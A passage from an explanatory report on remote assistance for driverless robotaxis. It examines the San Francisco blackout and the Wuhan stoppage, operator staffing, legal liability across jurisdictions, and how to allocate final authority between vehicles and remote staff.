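Emergency crews also had to wait when calling Waymo's dedicated hotline. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. To meet California's newer 30-second limit for answering emergency crews during a blackout, a company must keep staff available to take their calls.

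Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency crews retrieved it. Some stops were unrelated to the dark traffic lights, because the count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not vehicles.

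The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a bus or another public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, since busy crews had little time to write reports. SFMTA says it cannot fully separate the trouble the cars caused from the effects of the power cut.

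Lost connections may have added to the problems caused by staff shortages. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo blames the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections. Either way, a disaster can increase the demand for operators while making them harder to reach.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they send fewer requests for help. An internal alert goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a triage system. It would not disclose the ratio of operators to vehicles or when it would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA.

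### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and officials responded along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

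The early reports do not establish the cause. Police called it a "system failure" and were still investigating the next day, according to Reuters (2026). Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reported that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communications breakdown was the more likely explanation, but neither the message nor his opinion is an official finding.

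If the network did fail, more operators would not have helped, because the cars could not have contacted them. Each car would have had to get out of traffic by itself, and many evidently did not.

### More staff and shorter requests

Hiring more operators doesn't change who holds authority, but it makes it more likely that someone is available to use it. In the bad hour described above, the company would need about 190 agents to prevent a lasting queue. On an ordinary day, nearly three-quarters of them would have nothing to do. Zoox told Markey that it can call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre when its operators are busy. This is cheaper than keeping everyone on duty, but in the example hundreds of vehicles stop before any extra staff could log in.

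Shorter requests also increase capacity. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) proposes an interface in which operators give commands such as "bypass from left", which is much faster than steering round an obstacle and may demand less concentration. If requests took 30 seconds instead of a minute, 2,100 vehicles would keep moving in the bad hour instead of 1,050. But Waymo already judges its agents partly on handling time, and the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows the risk of a quick mistake.

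Giving an operator several vehicles at once is riskier than giving them one at a time, because an operator with two requests open has authority over both vehicles but can study only one properly. In the control centre that Wolf and colleagues describe, a fleet manager watches many vehicles but a remote operator deals with only one at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) instead tests how well one operator can handle parallel requests at roadworks, with a second screen for another vehicle's front camera. It also raises the problem of time and attention lost in switching between vehicles.

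### Choosing which vehicle waits

A priority rule can make a great difference to the few vehicles whose position matters most, though it does not shorten the queue. In the example, 70 agents together finish a request every 0.9 seconds, so an urgent request at the front of the queue would wait about a second. If one request in twenty were urgent, the others would wait about a minute and a half longer.

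Whoever writes the priority rule largely decides which vehicles get an operator. The rule also needs information from outside the vehicle, because a robotaxi at a dark junction may not detect that an ambulance three cars back needs its lane, whereas a city dispatcher would know. Calls from emergency crews should therefore move a vehicle to the front of the queue, which requires a staffed hotline. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short messages from the vehicles to identify which are likely to need an operator's attention. This could help staff intervene before a vehicle stops, as long as the network is working.

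### Letting the vehicle go without an answer

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests for help. Once the company marks a region as blacked out, its cars can cross more dark junctions without sending one. Authority over those crossings passes from the agent to the driving system, and whoever marks the region gains influence over every car in it. A wrong decision to mark a region could affect hundreds of cars, for example if a few lights there are still working.

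The change seems justified for dark traffic lights. Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and says that its cars now recognise dead signals confidently in most situations. If so, cars that were able to cross had to wait for authority to do so, and the waiting blocked streets. The share of confirmations in which an agent stopped a car from making a mistake would be better evidence, but neither of Waymo's accounts gives it. If agents often corrected the cars, removing the check would be much harder to defend.

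A simple time limit, such as letting a car proceed if nobody answers within 30 seconds, would be a worse solution because it would remove the human check just when junctions were most chaotic. It would also let a car proceed without an answer to questions that always need one, such as whether somebody is under the vehicle. Engineers should decide in advance which questions a car may settle without a human.

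### Withdrawing vehicles early

A company can also take vehicles off the road before the queue forms. In the example, 70 agents can keep up with about 1,120 vehicles that each request help every 15 minutes, so the operations staff would have to park the other 1,880. The staff's order to park overrides the passengers' choice of destination and the driving system's plan to continue. This decision covers the whole fleet, unlike an agent's answer to a single vehicle.

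The decision to suspend service has to come early. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge in requests, and most of the city's reports came after that. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman called the episode an operational management failure and thought Waymo should have suspended service sooner. The decision may not have been entirely Waymo's, since Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company and asked it to remove the cars immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

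Some companies could build the limit into dispatch. Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are and offers fewer rides when necessary. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) does something similar in a mathematical model, which plans trips so that the number of remote controllers in use never exceeds the number available:

controllers in use during each time interval ≤ controllers available

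This works for help that planners can foresee, such as at a difficult junction on the route. For a power cut, the company needs a trigger like Waymo's new alert, and someone authorized to act on it without waiting for the mayor to call.

Withdrawing vehicles is much harder once they have stopped. After the San Francisco outage, people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, and could get in and drive them away. Without steering wheels, each car would have needed a plug-in controller or a tow truck, in a city where the traffic lights were out. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test those plans with the city, on the road if necessary.

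## Who is legally responsible when nobody on board can drive

When a human driver runs a red light, the police can fine the driver, and anyone the car injures can claim compensation for careless driving. A robotaxi without manual controls has no driver, and its passengers cannot brake. Lawmakers and courts still have to decide who pays the fine, who compensates the injured person and who must prevent a repeat, which may be different parties.

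Several US states name a substitute for the driver. Britain instead gives separate duties to the company behind the driving system and the company that runs the trip. Two new UN instruments govern whether a vehicle may go on the market, and largely leave crashes to national law.

### A wrong answer at a temporary traffic light

Suppose a robotaxi without a steering wheel stops at a temporary traffic light beside roadworks. Low sun prevents its cameras from picking up which lamp is lit, so the driving system prompts a remote assistant to say whether its light is green. The assistant works abroad for a contractor. She looks at the signal for the wrong lane and answers "yes" after four seconds, but the robotaxi's light is red. The driving system accepts her answer, detects nothing in the junction and sets off. A cyclist with a green light comes out from behind a parked lorry, and the robotaxi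 brakes too late, hits the cyclist and breaks her leg.

The assistant made the obvious mistake, but three companies also contributed. The developer wrote software that relied on a single answer, the fleet company ran the trip, and the contractor trained the assistant. One company often fills several of these roles. Waymo, for example, develops its driving system and runs the fleet.

### Texas, Arizona and California

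Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), an engaged driving system "is the operator of the vehicle". The previous law treated the system's owner as the operator, and only for assessing compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. The new text covers purposes "including" assessing that compliance, but does not specify the others.

The police must issue any citation to the vehicle's owner or, for a commercial service, to the company that holds the state's authorization. The law took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver have needed an authorization since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. In the cyclist's case, the police would cite the fleet company for the red light, assuming it holds the authorization.

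The Texas law does not mention remote assistants. It requires companies to tell emergency crews how to reach a "fleet support specialist", but gives that person no role in driving. It also defines a "human driver" as someone in the vehicle, which excludes a person who steers remotely. Tesla reported that its driving system was engaged in all five of its crashes involving a remote driver, four of which happened in Texas after the law took effect. If "engaged" means the same thing in the statute as in those reports, the software was the legal operator while a person was steering.

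The law also leaves a gap in the duties that follow a collision. It assigns them to "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver. The robotaxi cannot comfort the cyclist or give a statement, and the law does not specify which member of staff must act for it.

Texas can also suspend or restrict an authorization if a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, meaning it has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. The company first gets time to correct the problem. If the company contests a final decision and the state does not hold a hearing in time, it automatically gets its authorization back.

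Arizona's rule is narrower. The Arizona State Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* treats an engaged system as the driver or operator only when judging whether it complied with traffic and vehicle laws. Before running vehicles without a human driver, a company must file a statement acknowledging that it may receive citations. Justia's *§ 28-9708* (2025) lets the state suspend a vehicle's registration if the vehicle is dangerous and "not in safe mechanical condition". That test fits the cyclist's case badly, because the robotaxi's brakes and steering worked properly.

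California directs its enforcement at the manufacturer. The California DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, police who see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) distinguishes the manufacturer from an "end user" who owns or leases the vehicle. If the developer and the fleet owner were separate companies, California would therefore send its notice to the developer, while Texas would cite the fleet owner.

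The DMV also changed its definitions of "remote assistant" and "remote driver" to match SAE's, after companies complained that the draft did not fit industry standards. California has adopted the boundary between the two roles that Koopman disputes, and under its rules the woman who misread the light is a remote assistant.

Injury claims are separate from traffic citations. Texas requires liability insurance, but its law on driverless vehicles does not settle whose fault the insurer must cover when someone is injured, and Arizona's section does not address injury claims. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida asked Susanna Gallun, a transport-law researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, what would happen after a remote assistant's mistake. Gallun said that an employer is ordinarily liable for an employee's negligence, but that laws naming the driving system as the driver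 leave remote assistance in a "gray zone". In Texas, she said, claims about defective products and the company's conduct replace claims against a driver.

A product liability claim would be hard for the cyclist to win. Her lawyers would have to show that the driving system was defective. Koopman says this would require reverse engineering the software, which most victims could not afford.

But the cyclist may have an easier claim. The Texas law determines who operates the vehicle, and it doesn't cancel a company's ordinary duty to take care when its staff give safety information. The cyclist could argue that the assistant did her job carelessly, without having to prove that the assistant was driving. The fleet company would probably reply that the contractor employed the assistant and should pay. Gallun contrasts Texas with Alabama, where a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle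 is its legal operator. That rule would help somebody hit by a remotely driven lorry, but probably not this cyclist, because the assistant only answered a question.

### Britain's two responsible companies

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024 and covers roads and other public places in Great Britain. It requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the entity will usually be the manufacturer or developer.

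A "user-in-charge" is somebody in the vehicle who is in a position to take control. A trip without one also needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. A robotaxi without manual controls cannot have a user-in-charge, so it would always need a licensed operator. The operator stays responsible if a remote driver takes over, because the trip still counts as one with no user-in-charge.

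Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence if a person were controlling it. Regulators must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary person's state of mind, so they do not have to ask what the software "knew". The robotaxi would commit an infraction by running the red light, even though the driving system had received the answer "yes". The government could then vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

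The two companies' shares of responsibility for the cyclist's injury are less certain. The self-driving entity seems responsible for a system that set off on the basis of one unconfirmed answer. The licensed operator seems responsible for that answer, because handling the vehicle's prompt was part of responding to a problem on the journey.

The Act's definition of a vehicle's "equipment" may help to separate the two companies' responsibilities. It includes electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with equipment inside it, which could cover the assistant's screen and the software that wrote her prompt. The self-driving entity would then be at fault if the picture did not show which lane each light controlled. If the picture was clear but the assistant was badly trained or rushed, the licensed operator would be at fault. This division is sensible, but the Act does not spell it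 out, and because both responsibilities are only "general", each company could blame the other. Later regulations will have to set their detailed duties.

The assistant does not seem to be a driver under the Act, since she answered one question and was not monitoring the road in order to intervene. She also lacks a user-in-charge's immunity from driving offences, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle.

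Investigators could still question her abroad. The government can issue a notice requiring a company to produce anyone who does paid work for it, even if that person has no other link to the United Kingdom. If the notice names her and she knows about it, she commits an offence by refusing to attend without a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors generally cannot use her answers against her in a criminal trial, unless the charge concerns something like lying to the investigators. This makes it safer for her to admit that she looked at the wrong light.

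The Act's heaviest penalties are for hiding dangers from the government. Suppose the licensed operator found that its assistants misread one temporary light in 50, and left this out of a required report. The maximum sentence for withholding such information is five years, or 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured somebody. A senior manager who agreed to withhold the information can also be guilty. So can the person the company nominated as responsible for it, unless that person took all reasonable precautions.

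An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The cyclist would therefore not have to prove a defect in the software or choose among four possible defendants.

Most of the 2024 scheme is not yet in operation, and no company seems to hold either of the two responsible roles yet. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the scheme until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Carrilho reported in Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that full implementation still depended on further regulations and that the government was aiming for 2027.

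### The UN rules on approval

The UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for both new instruments on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles that Regulation No. 185 covers.

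Regulation No. 185 did not take effect with the vote and will do so in late January 2027 at the earliest. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's members do. UN News had expected this to take about a month in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The global technical regulation applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own rules.

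Both instruments make the manufacturer responsible for safety before anything goes wrong. It must run an audited safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor and report on its vehicles in use. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on tests with a pass mark.

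After the cyclist's injury, an approval authority applying Regulation No. 185 could ask whether the safety case allowed for wrong answers from remote assistants. If the safety case assumed that assistants were always right, the manufacturer would have a serious problem. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data, which would help investigators reconstruct the crash, especially if the data included the assistant's answer.

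The instruments do not settle who should compensate the cyclist or face prosecution, and they provide little guidance on remote assistance. Regulation No. 185 contains 19 references to "remote", according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The regulation defines only one form of remote support, remote termination, which is disabling an automated feature from a distance. The rules specify when a vehicle must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", but not what a remote assistant must do for the vehicle.

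The drafters are working on this gap. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom proposed separate categories for remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It also suggested possible future requirements for driving systems that do not receive the remote support they expect. Such requirements would help a robotaxi left waiting in a power cut, but not one that quickly received a wrong answer. The paper leaves remote assistance itself for further consideration.

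A second British paper considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would spare a developer from repeating the same assessment for every vehicle model, but the paper warned that it could make legal responsibility unclear. If one company built the robotaxi and another built its driving system, each could cite the other's approval to argue that the other was responsible.

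### Blaming the nearest person

Regardless of the statute, a company can still fire the assistant and describe the crash as human error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

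In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish discusses the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who seldom flew by hand at that height had a few minutes to make sense of confusing readings. Much of the public discussion afterwards concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. In a highly automated system, many people and machines share control over what happens.
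2. The designers' choices are old and hard to see by the time of an accident, while the operator's last action is recent and easy to describe.
3. People looking for a cause therefore tend to settle on the operator.
4. The operator then receives more blame than her share of control would justify.
5. This is unfair to her, and it lets the designers leave the underlying fault in place.

The first four steps are claims about what tends to happen, and a few famous accidents are not enough to establish how often it happens. The last step is a moral claim, similar to the HAVEit researchers' rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority.

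The school bus incident in Austin shows how easily the pattern could arise. People remember the agent's "No", but others wrote the prompt that combined two questions and decided that one answer was enough for the car to set off.

Operators do make careless mistakes. The assistant in the cyclist's case could have checked which lane the light was for, or asked for more time. Elish argues only that blame should be in proportion to control, so the assistant can still be partly at fault. A reprimand for a careless glance might be fair, but holding her solely responsible for the broken leg would not be.

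Traffic law blames drivers, and Koopman thinks some assistants help to drive. But he also wants the law to impose the same duty of care on a "computer driver" as on a human one, according to Yoshida. A company could then be liable for careless driving without anyone having to single out the assistant.

### Tracing a decision to someone who understood it

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach the problem from the other direction. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they ask what has to be true of a machine before a person can fairly answer for what it does. Having a human press a button is not enough, because she may not know what the button will do. They propose two conditions:

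- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. A robotaxi that sets off when it has a good reason to wait fails this condition.
- *Tracing*: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

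They assume that blaming someone fairly for a machine's actions requires meaningful human control. Control is meaningful only if both conditions hold. A person can take part in a decision when neither condition holds, so her presence alone does not ensure that anyone can be fairly blamed.

The assistant in the cyclist's case probably fails the tracing condition, because she had more power than she realised. She did not know that the driving system had no other evidence about the light, or that a lorry was hiding part of the junction. If her training had described her answers as advice that the car could reject, she may have expected a second check.

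The difficulty lay more in what the remote assistant could see and know than in how short the exchange was. A worker who waves cars past roadworks decides just as quickly, but he can see both directions and knows that a driver will move when he waves. A remote assistant could come close to this if her screen showed her the whole junction, warned her that the car would set off if she answered "yes", and let her answer "unsure". Germany's technical supervisor, who has a legal duty to assess each manoeuvre, is closer to meeting the condition than somebody who answers a narrow question about a lamp.

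A company could reply that the assistant does not have to meet the condition alone. Its engineers know how the software uses her answer, its trainers know how often assistants make mistakes, and its operations staff know the junction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be anywhere in the chain from design to use, so an engineer or a manager could qualify instead.

This reply is only partly convincing, because different people can each know part of a risk without any of them understanding the whole. Suppose assistants answer 10,000 questions about traffic lights in a month. The engineers assume one mistake in 1,000, or ten a month, and judge that relying on a single answer is safe enough. The training department has measured one in 50, or 200 a month, but has never told the engineers. The company as a whole has the information needed to foresee the cyclist's injury,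 but no one person there has all of it.

The company can fix this by assigning one person to bring the figures together. Preparing a safety case should require someone to do this, and Britain's nominated individual would have a strong personal reason to ask for the missing number. Because the tracing condition covers people who are *in a position* to understand, a manager with that job could not escape responsibility by never asking. The company's reply then succeeds, and the assistant is responsible only for how carefully she looked.

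It would be harder to make the reply work for a driving system that uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. In another October paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that such systems make it hard to find the root cause of an accident. Investigators might know that the assistant answered "yes" and that the robotaxi then moved, but be unable to establish that it moved because of her answer. The law could still make an insurer or a company pay for the injury to the cyclist's leg. But if even the engineers could not have known how the model would respond to a "yes", making the company pay would not mean that anyone had been in meaningful control.

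## Comparing the ways to assign final authority

A court decides who pays after a crash, but a company has to decide before the trip whose decision prevails when the vehicle and its remote staff disagree. There are four main arrangements:

- *Advice*: the vehicle decides, and remote operators can only inform it or make suggestions. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora describe their services this way.
- *Release*: a person must approve exceptional manoeuvres, and the vehicle may still refuse to carry them out. German law requires this for manoeuvres that would break a traffic rule.
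- *Remote takeover*: a remote operator may drive the vehicle as a last step. Tesla allows this, and Baidu's Apollo Go has used remote backup drivers, according to SowetanLIVE's *How Tesla plans to remotely operate its robotaxis*.
- *Roadside recovery*: the vehicle stops and waits for staff to reach it.

Companies can combine these ways of assigning final authority. Motional's operators approve or suggest a plan, and if that fails, the vehicle stays where it is while the company sends staff.

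### A flooded underpass

A robotaxi without manual controls has stopped 10 metres short of a flooded underpass on a two-lane street. A fire engine on its way to a car stranded in the water has pulled up behind, so the robotaxi cannot reverse. It could clear the lane by driving about 12 metres across a solid line into a yard on the other side of the street. Its passenger feels faint and wants to go to hospital. The remote operator's video arrives a second late and keeps freezing.

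The best outcome is for the robotaxi to move into the yard, where the fire crew can look after the passenger, and the worst is for it to drive into the water with her inside.

Under the advice arrangement, the driving system can act before anyone answers. If it recognises the fire engine and finds the yard, it clears the lane within seconds, even with a weak connection. If it does not recognise the yard as somewhere it may drive, the operator can draw a path, which requires one short message rather than a continuous stream of commands. However, the system could wrongly classify the water as shallow enough to cross. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove in anyway.

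Under the release arrangement, the system proposes crossing the solid line and waits for an operator's approval. An operator who can see the scene clearly could approve within seconds, and the vehicle would still check for firefighters on foot before it moved. But she should not approve a proposal from a frozen image, so the robotaxi may block the fire engine even though it has found a safe way out. The same rule could save the passenger if the system proposed driving through the water.

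With remote takeover, the operator could steer into the yard even if the driving system had found no path. At 2 mph the move would take about 13 seconds, and the vehicle would be 90 centimetres ahead of where her video showed it. At 10 mph, Tesla's maximum for remote driving, it would be 4.5 metres ahead, almost half the distance to the water. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that remote driving can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for emergency crews or Tesla's own staff. But the car checks the connection quality before it accepts commands, so on this street it might reject hers and have to wait for them anyway.

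Under roadside recovery, the robotaxi stays out of the water but blocks the fire engine until an employee arrives with a plug-in controller. If that takes 20 minutes, the crew will probably push the robotaxi aside or continue on foot.

The passenger cannot choose the way out under any of the four arrangements. She can open the door and ask the crew for help, but a Waymo car or a Cybercab would then stay where it was. If the robotaxi is about to move, the crew should let it reach the yard first.

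### Where each arrangement fails

| Arrangement | If the connection is lost | In an unfamiliar situation | If the vehicle's perception is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Continues alone if it can, otherwise stops | Asks for help but may act on its own judgement | Acts on the mistake unless it asks for help and accepts a correction |
| Release | Stays put without the approval it needs | Stops, proposes a manoeuvre and waits | The operator can refuse approval, but only if the vehicle asks for it |
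| Remote takeover | Has to stop by itself, perhaps in the middle of a manoeuvre | The operator drives | The operator can drive past a false obstacle but may miss a real one |
| Roadside recovery | Stays put until staff arrive | Stays put until staff arrive | Staff can check the scene themselves, but only if the vehicle has stopped |

Stolte and colleagues classify systems by how they behave after a fault, and Brettin and colleagues apply this taxonomy to remote operation. A *fail-degraded* system keeps working, though less well, and remains safe. A *fail-safe* system gives up its function and moves to a defined safe condition. A *fail-unsafe* system cannot stay safe.

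When the connection drops, the advice arrangement can be fail-degraded, because the vehicle keeps driving without remote advice. Release and roadside recovery are at best fail-safe, and only if the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe. Remote takeover is fail-unsafe at any substantial speed unless the vehicle can stop safely by itself.

Release has an advantage when the vehicle's perception is wrong, because two parties must make a mistake before the vehicle does something dangerous. Suppose the driving system wrongly judges a flood passable once in 100 cases, and the operator does so once in 50. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only once in 5,000 cases. But each can also refuse a safe manoeuvre. If each does that once in 20 cases, one or the other blocks almost one safe manoeuvre in ten.

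These figures are invented, and the operator's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the vehicle's when the operator relies on its cameras. Both can mistake deep, muddy water over a road for shallow water. Still, the calculation suggests requiring a release when proceeding by mistake is much worse than waiting unnecessarily, such as when entering water or passing a school bus. A release is much less suitable for pulling aside for a fire engine.

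### Experiments on remote operation

Experiments in which operators handle the same situation by different methods would be a better basis for choosing between the arrangements. But results from different studies are hard to combine. A literature review by Schwindt et al. (2023), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that researchers use the same term for different tasks and also have more than one term for a single task. For example, "remote assistance" might mean approving a manoeuvre in one experiment and drawing a path in another, and these tasks could take very different amounts of time.

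Earlier work often treated remote operation as a temporary measure until full automation. Shi and colleagues cite Brecht et al. (2024) as an example. Work from 2025 is more specific about the operator's task. *Guiding, not Driving* describes short "bypass from left" commands, and *Introducing ROADS* describes parallel requests at roadworks.

The time an operator takes to get a vehicle past an obstacle helps with planning staff numbers, but it is a poor guide to who should have final authority, because a method that is fastest on a good connection may be the worst when the video freezes. An experiment comparing ways to assign authority should also cut the connection halfway through a manoeuvre and give some operators a misleading picture.

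### The argument for final authority on board

The usual argument for giving the vehicle the last word goes roughly like this:

1. Hazards on the road can develop within seconds.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the connection will work at any particular moment.
3. Safety must therefore not depend on a remote command arriving.
4. The vehicle must therefore have the last word.

The first two premises are sound. Koopman told Reuters, in the article SowetanLIVE carried, "Eventually you will lose connection at exactly the worst time." He thought this might never happen to a careful company with 10 cars, but would happen every day with a million. At a rate of one failure a day per million cars, a fleet of 10 would go about 270 years between failures. Waymo does not depend on remote driving, but if it did, its fleet of almost 4,000 would have a failure about every eight months.

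The third step follows, but the fourth is too strong. A better test is what happens if the remote command never arrives. A vehicle that needed a command to brake for a child would hit the child, so it must decide for itself when to brake or steer around hazards. But if it is waiting for permission to cross a junction and none comes, it stays where it is. A company can therefore give a person final authority over whether the vehicle proceeds, because safety doesn't depend on that command arriving.

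In practice, people already settle some of these questions. John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, told Reuters that the company's software is "the ultimate decisionmaker". But the same article describes a Waymo video in which a car sends a query about whether a street with emergency vehicles is open, and proceeds after a person answers yes.

One objection is that staying put can also be dangerous. A robotaxi on a level crossing cannot wait for permission while a train approaches, and the one at the underpass is delaying a rescue. Engineers can address this by letting the vehicle move to the nearest safe place without approval. That exception is much narrower than a general right to proceed. It would let the robotaxi at the underpass enter the yard, but driving into the water would still require approval.

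Final authority is harder to assign when a vehicle has just hit something. Waymo wrote to Markey, in the same set of letters as Interiano's, that an alert about a collision should reach its staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision in fast traffic, but after a collision with a pedestrian it would risk repeating Cruise's mistake of moving a car with somebody underneath. Waymo may well make exceptions, since its car in Santa Monica moved to the kerb only after a remote agent gave it directions. If Waymo has an exception for pedestrians, it would be worth publishing.

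The argument for on-board authority also holds only if the vehicle perceives the road well enough to use that authority. Giving the vehicle final authority protects people if the connection is lost, but not if the vehicle mistakes a flood for a wet road. Koopman told Reuters that letting the vehicle decide is risky too, because it may decide wrongly.

A remote power to stop the vehicle, one form of the remote intervention that Wolf and colleagues describe, would help here. An operator could use it to keep the vehicle out of water that the system had misjudged. The vehicle would still brake for hazards by itself, so it would be no less safe if the remote command did not arrive. The benefit would be limited because most companies' operators look at a vehicle only after it requests help, and it doesn't send a request when its system is confident in a wrong judgment.

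### The argument for keeping some manual control

Some people want to keep a way to drive the vehicle by hand because remote help can fail in several ways at once, as it did during the San Francisco power cut. Controls that a person beside the vehicle can use would let her move it without remote help.

Several remote channels may provide less backup than they appear to, because one event can disable them all. Suppose the vehicle cannot reach an operator once in 100 attempts, and an officer cannot get through to the company's hotline once in 20. If these failures were independent, both channels would fail once in 2,000 cases. But if one case in 200 falls during a blackout that disables both, they fail together at least ten times as often. A third channel on the same network would not help much.

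Manual controls do not depend on the network, although the officer who moved the Waymo car in Austin still needed the company's permission to use them.

There are several objections to manual controls:

- *Misuse by passengers.* A drunk passenger might grab the wheel, or a child might press a pedal. Locked controls would prevent most of this, as would a controller that is not kept in the cabin.
- *Unqualified users.* A bystander who tries to help may never have driven, or may drive into the water. This is a good reason to limit who can unlock the controls and how fast the vehicle can go.
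- *Cost.* A full set of controls takes up space and adds parts that can fail. But in DeMattia's view, steering wheels and pedals do not hold back innovation, since most now work electronically anyway. A purpose-built robotaxi already steers and brakes by electronic command, so a simple controller would probably add far less than a full driver's seat.
- *Purpose.* Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, thinks it makes no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no human is meant to drive.

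Morrison's objection is convincing for a driver's seat with a wheel and pedals, which nobody would use on a normal trip, but much weaker for a control meant only to move a stuck vehicle. Lifts also normally run without an operator, but a rescue crew should still have a way to move one. Morrison has himself highlighted the danger of companies remotely moving robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews, and DeMattia asks whether a steering wheel would be useful in that situation.

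If the requirement ended, companies could still fit manual controls voluntarily. But a company pays for the controls, while much of the benefit goes to people stuck behind its vehicles, so it may fit fewer than the public would want.

### A low-speed control for trained responders

A compromise would be a small controller that lets trained police officers, firefighters and recovery staff move the vehicle at walking pace. They could plug it into a covered socket on the outside, so passengers would never have access to it. At 3 mph, a firefighter could move the robotaxi from the underpass into the yard in about nine seconds.

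The controller must work without a mobile network or the company's permission, so that it still works when the other systems fail. Tesla's on-screen joystick does not meet this condition because a Tesla representative has to unlock it. Motional's physical key for emergency crews in Nevada comes closer, but it is for a car with ordinary controls, which it switches to manual mode. A new design would also need enough reserve power to release the parking brake and turn the wheels after the main supply fails.

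The vehicle should still brake for people while the firefighter moves it. But its sensors might also stop it for a row of cones or a harmless puddle, preventing her from moving it. One solution is a second button that the firefighter holds down to override automatic braking. She can see what is in front of the vehicle, and at 3 mph it can stop within about a foot once she releases the button and the brakes come on.

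Training would be much easier if every company used the same socket and controls. One stolen controller might then work on every make, but the speed limit would reduce the harm. A thief would need 20 minutes to drive a robotaxi one mile, and the company and the police would probably be tracking it.

This controller would supplement remote operators. An empty robotaxi can block a street at 3 a.m. with no trained person nearby, and a remote operator could suggest a way out within seconds. The controller is for cases in which remote help fails and somebody is already beside the vehicle.

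### Powers an intruder could gain

Every power that a company gives to somebody outside the vehicle is also a power that an intruder could gain. In February 2026 Markey warned that hostile actors who took over an overseas assistance centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). Whether that is realistic depends on what the staff there can do:

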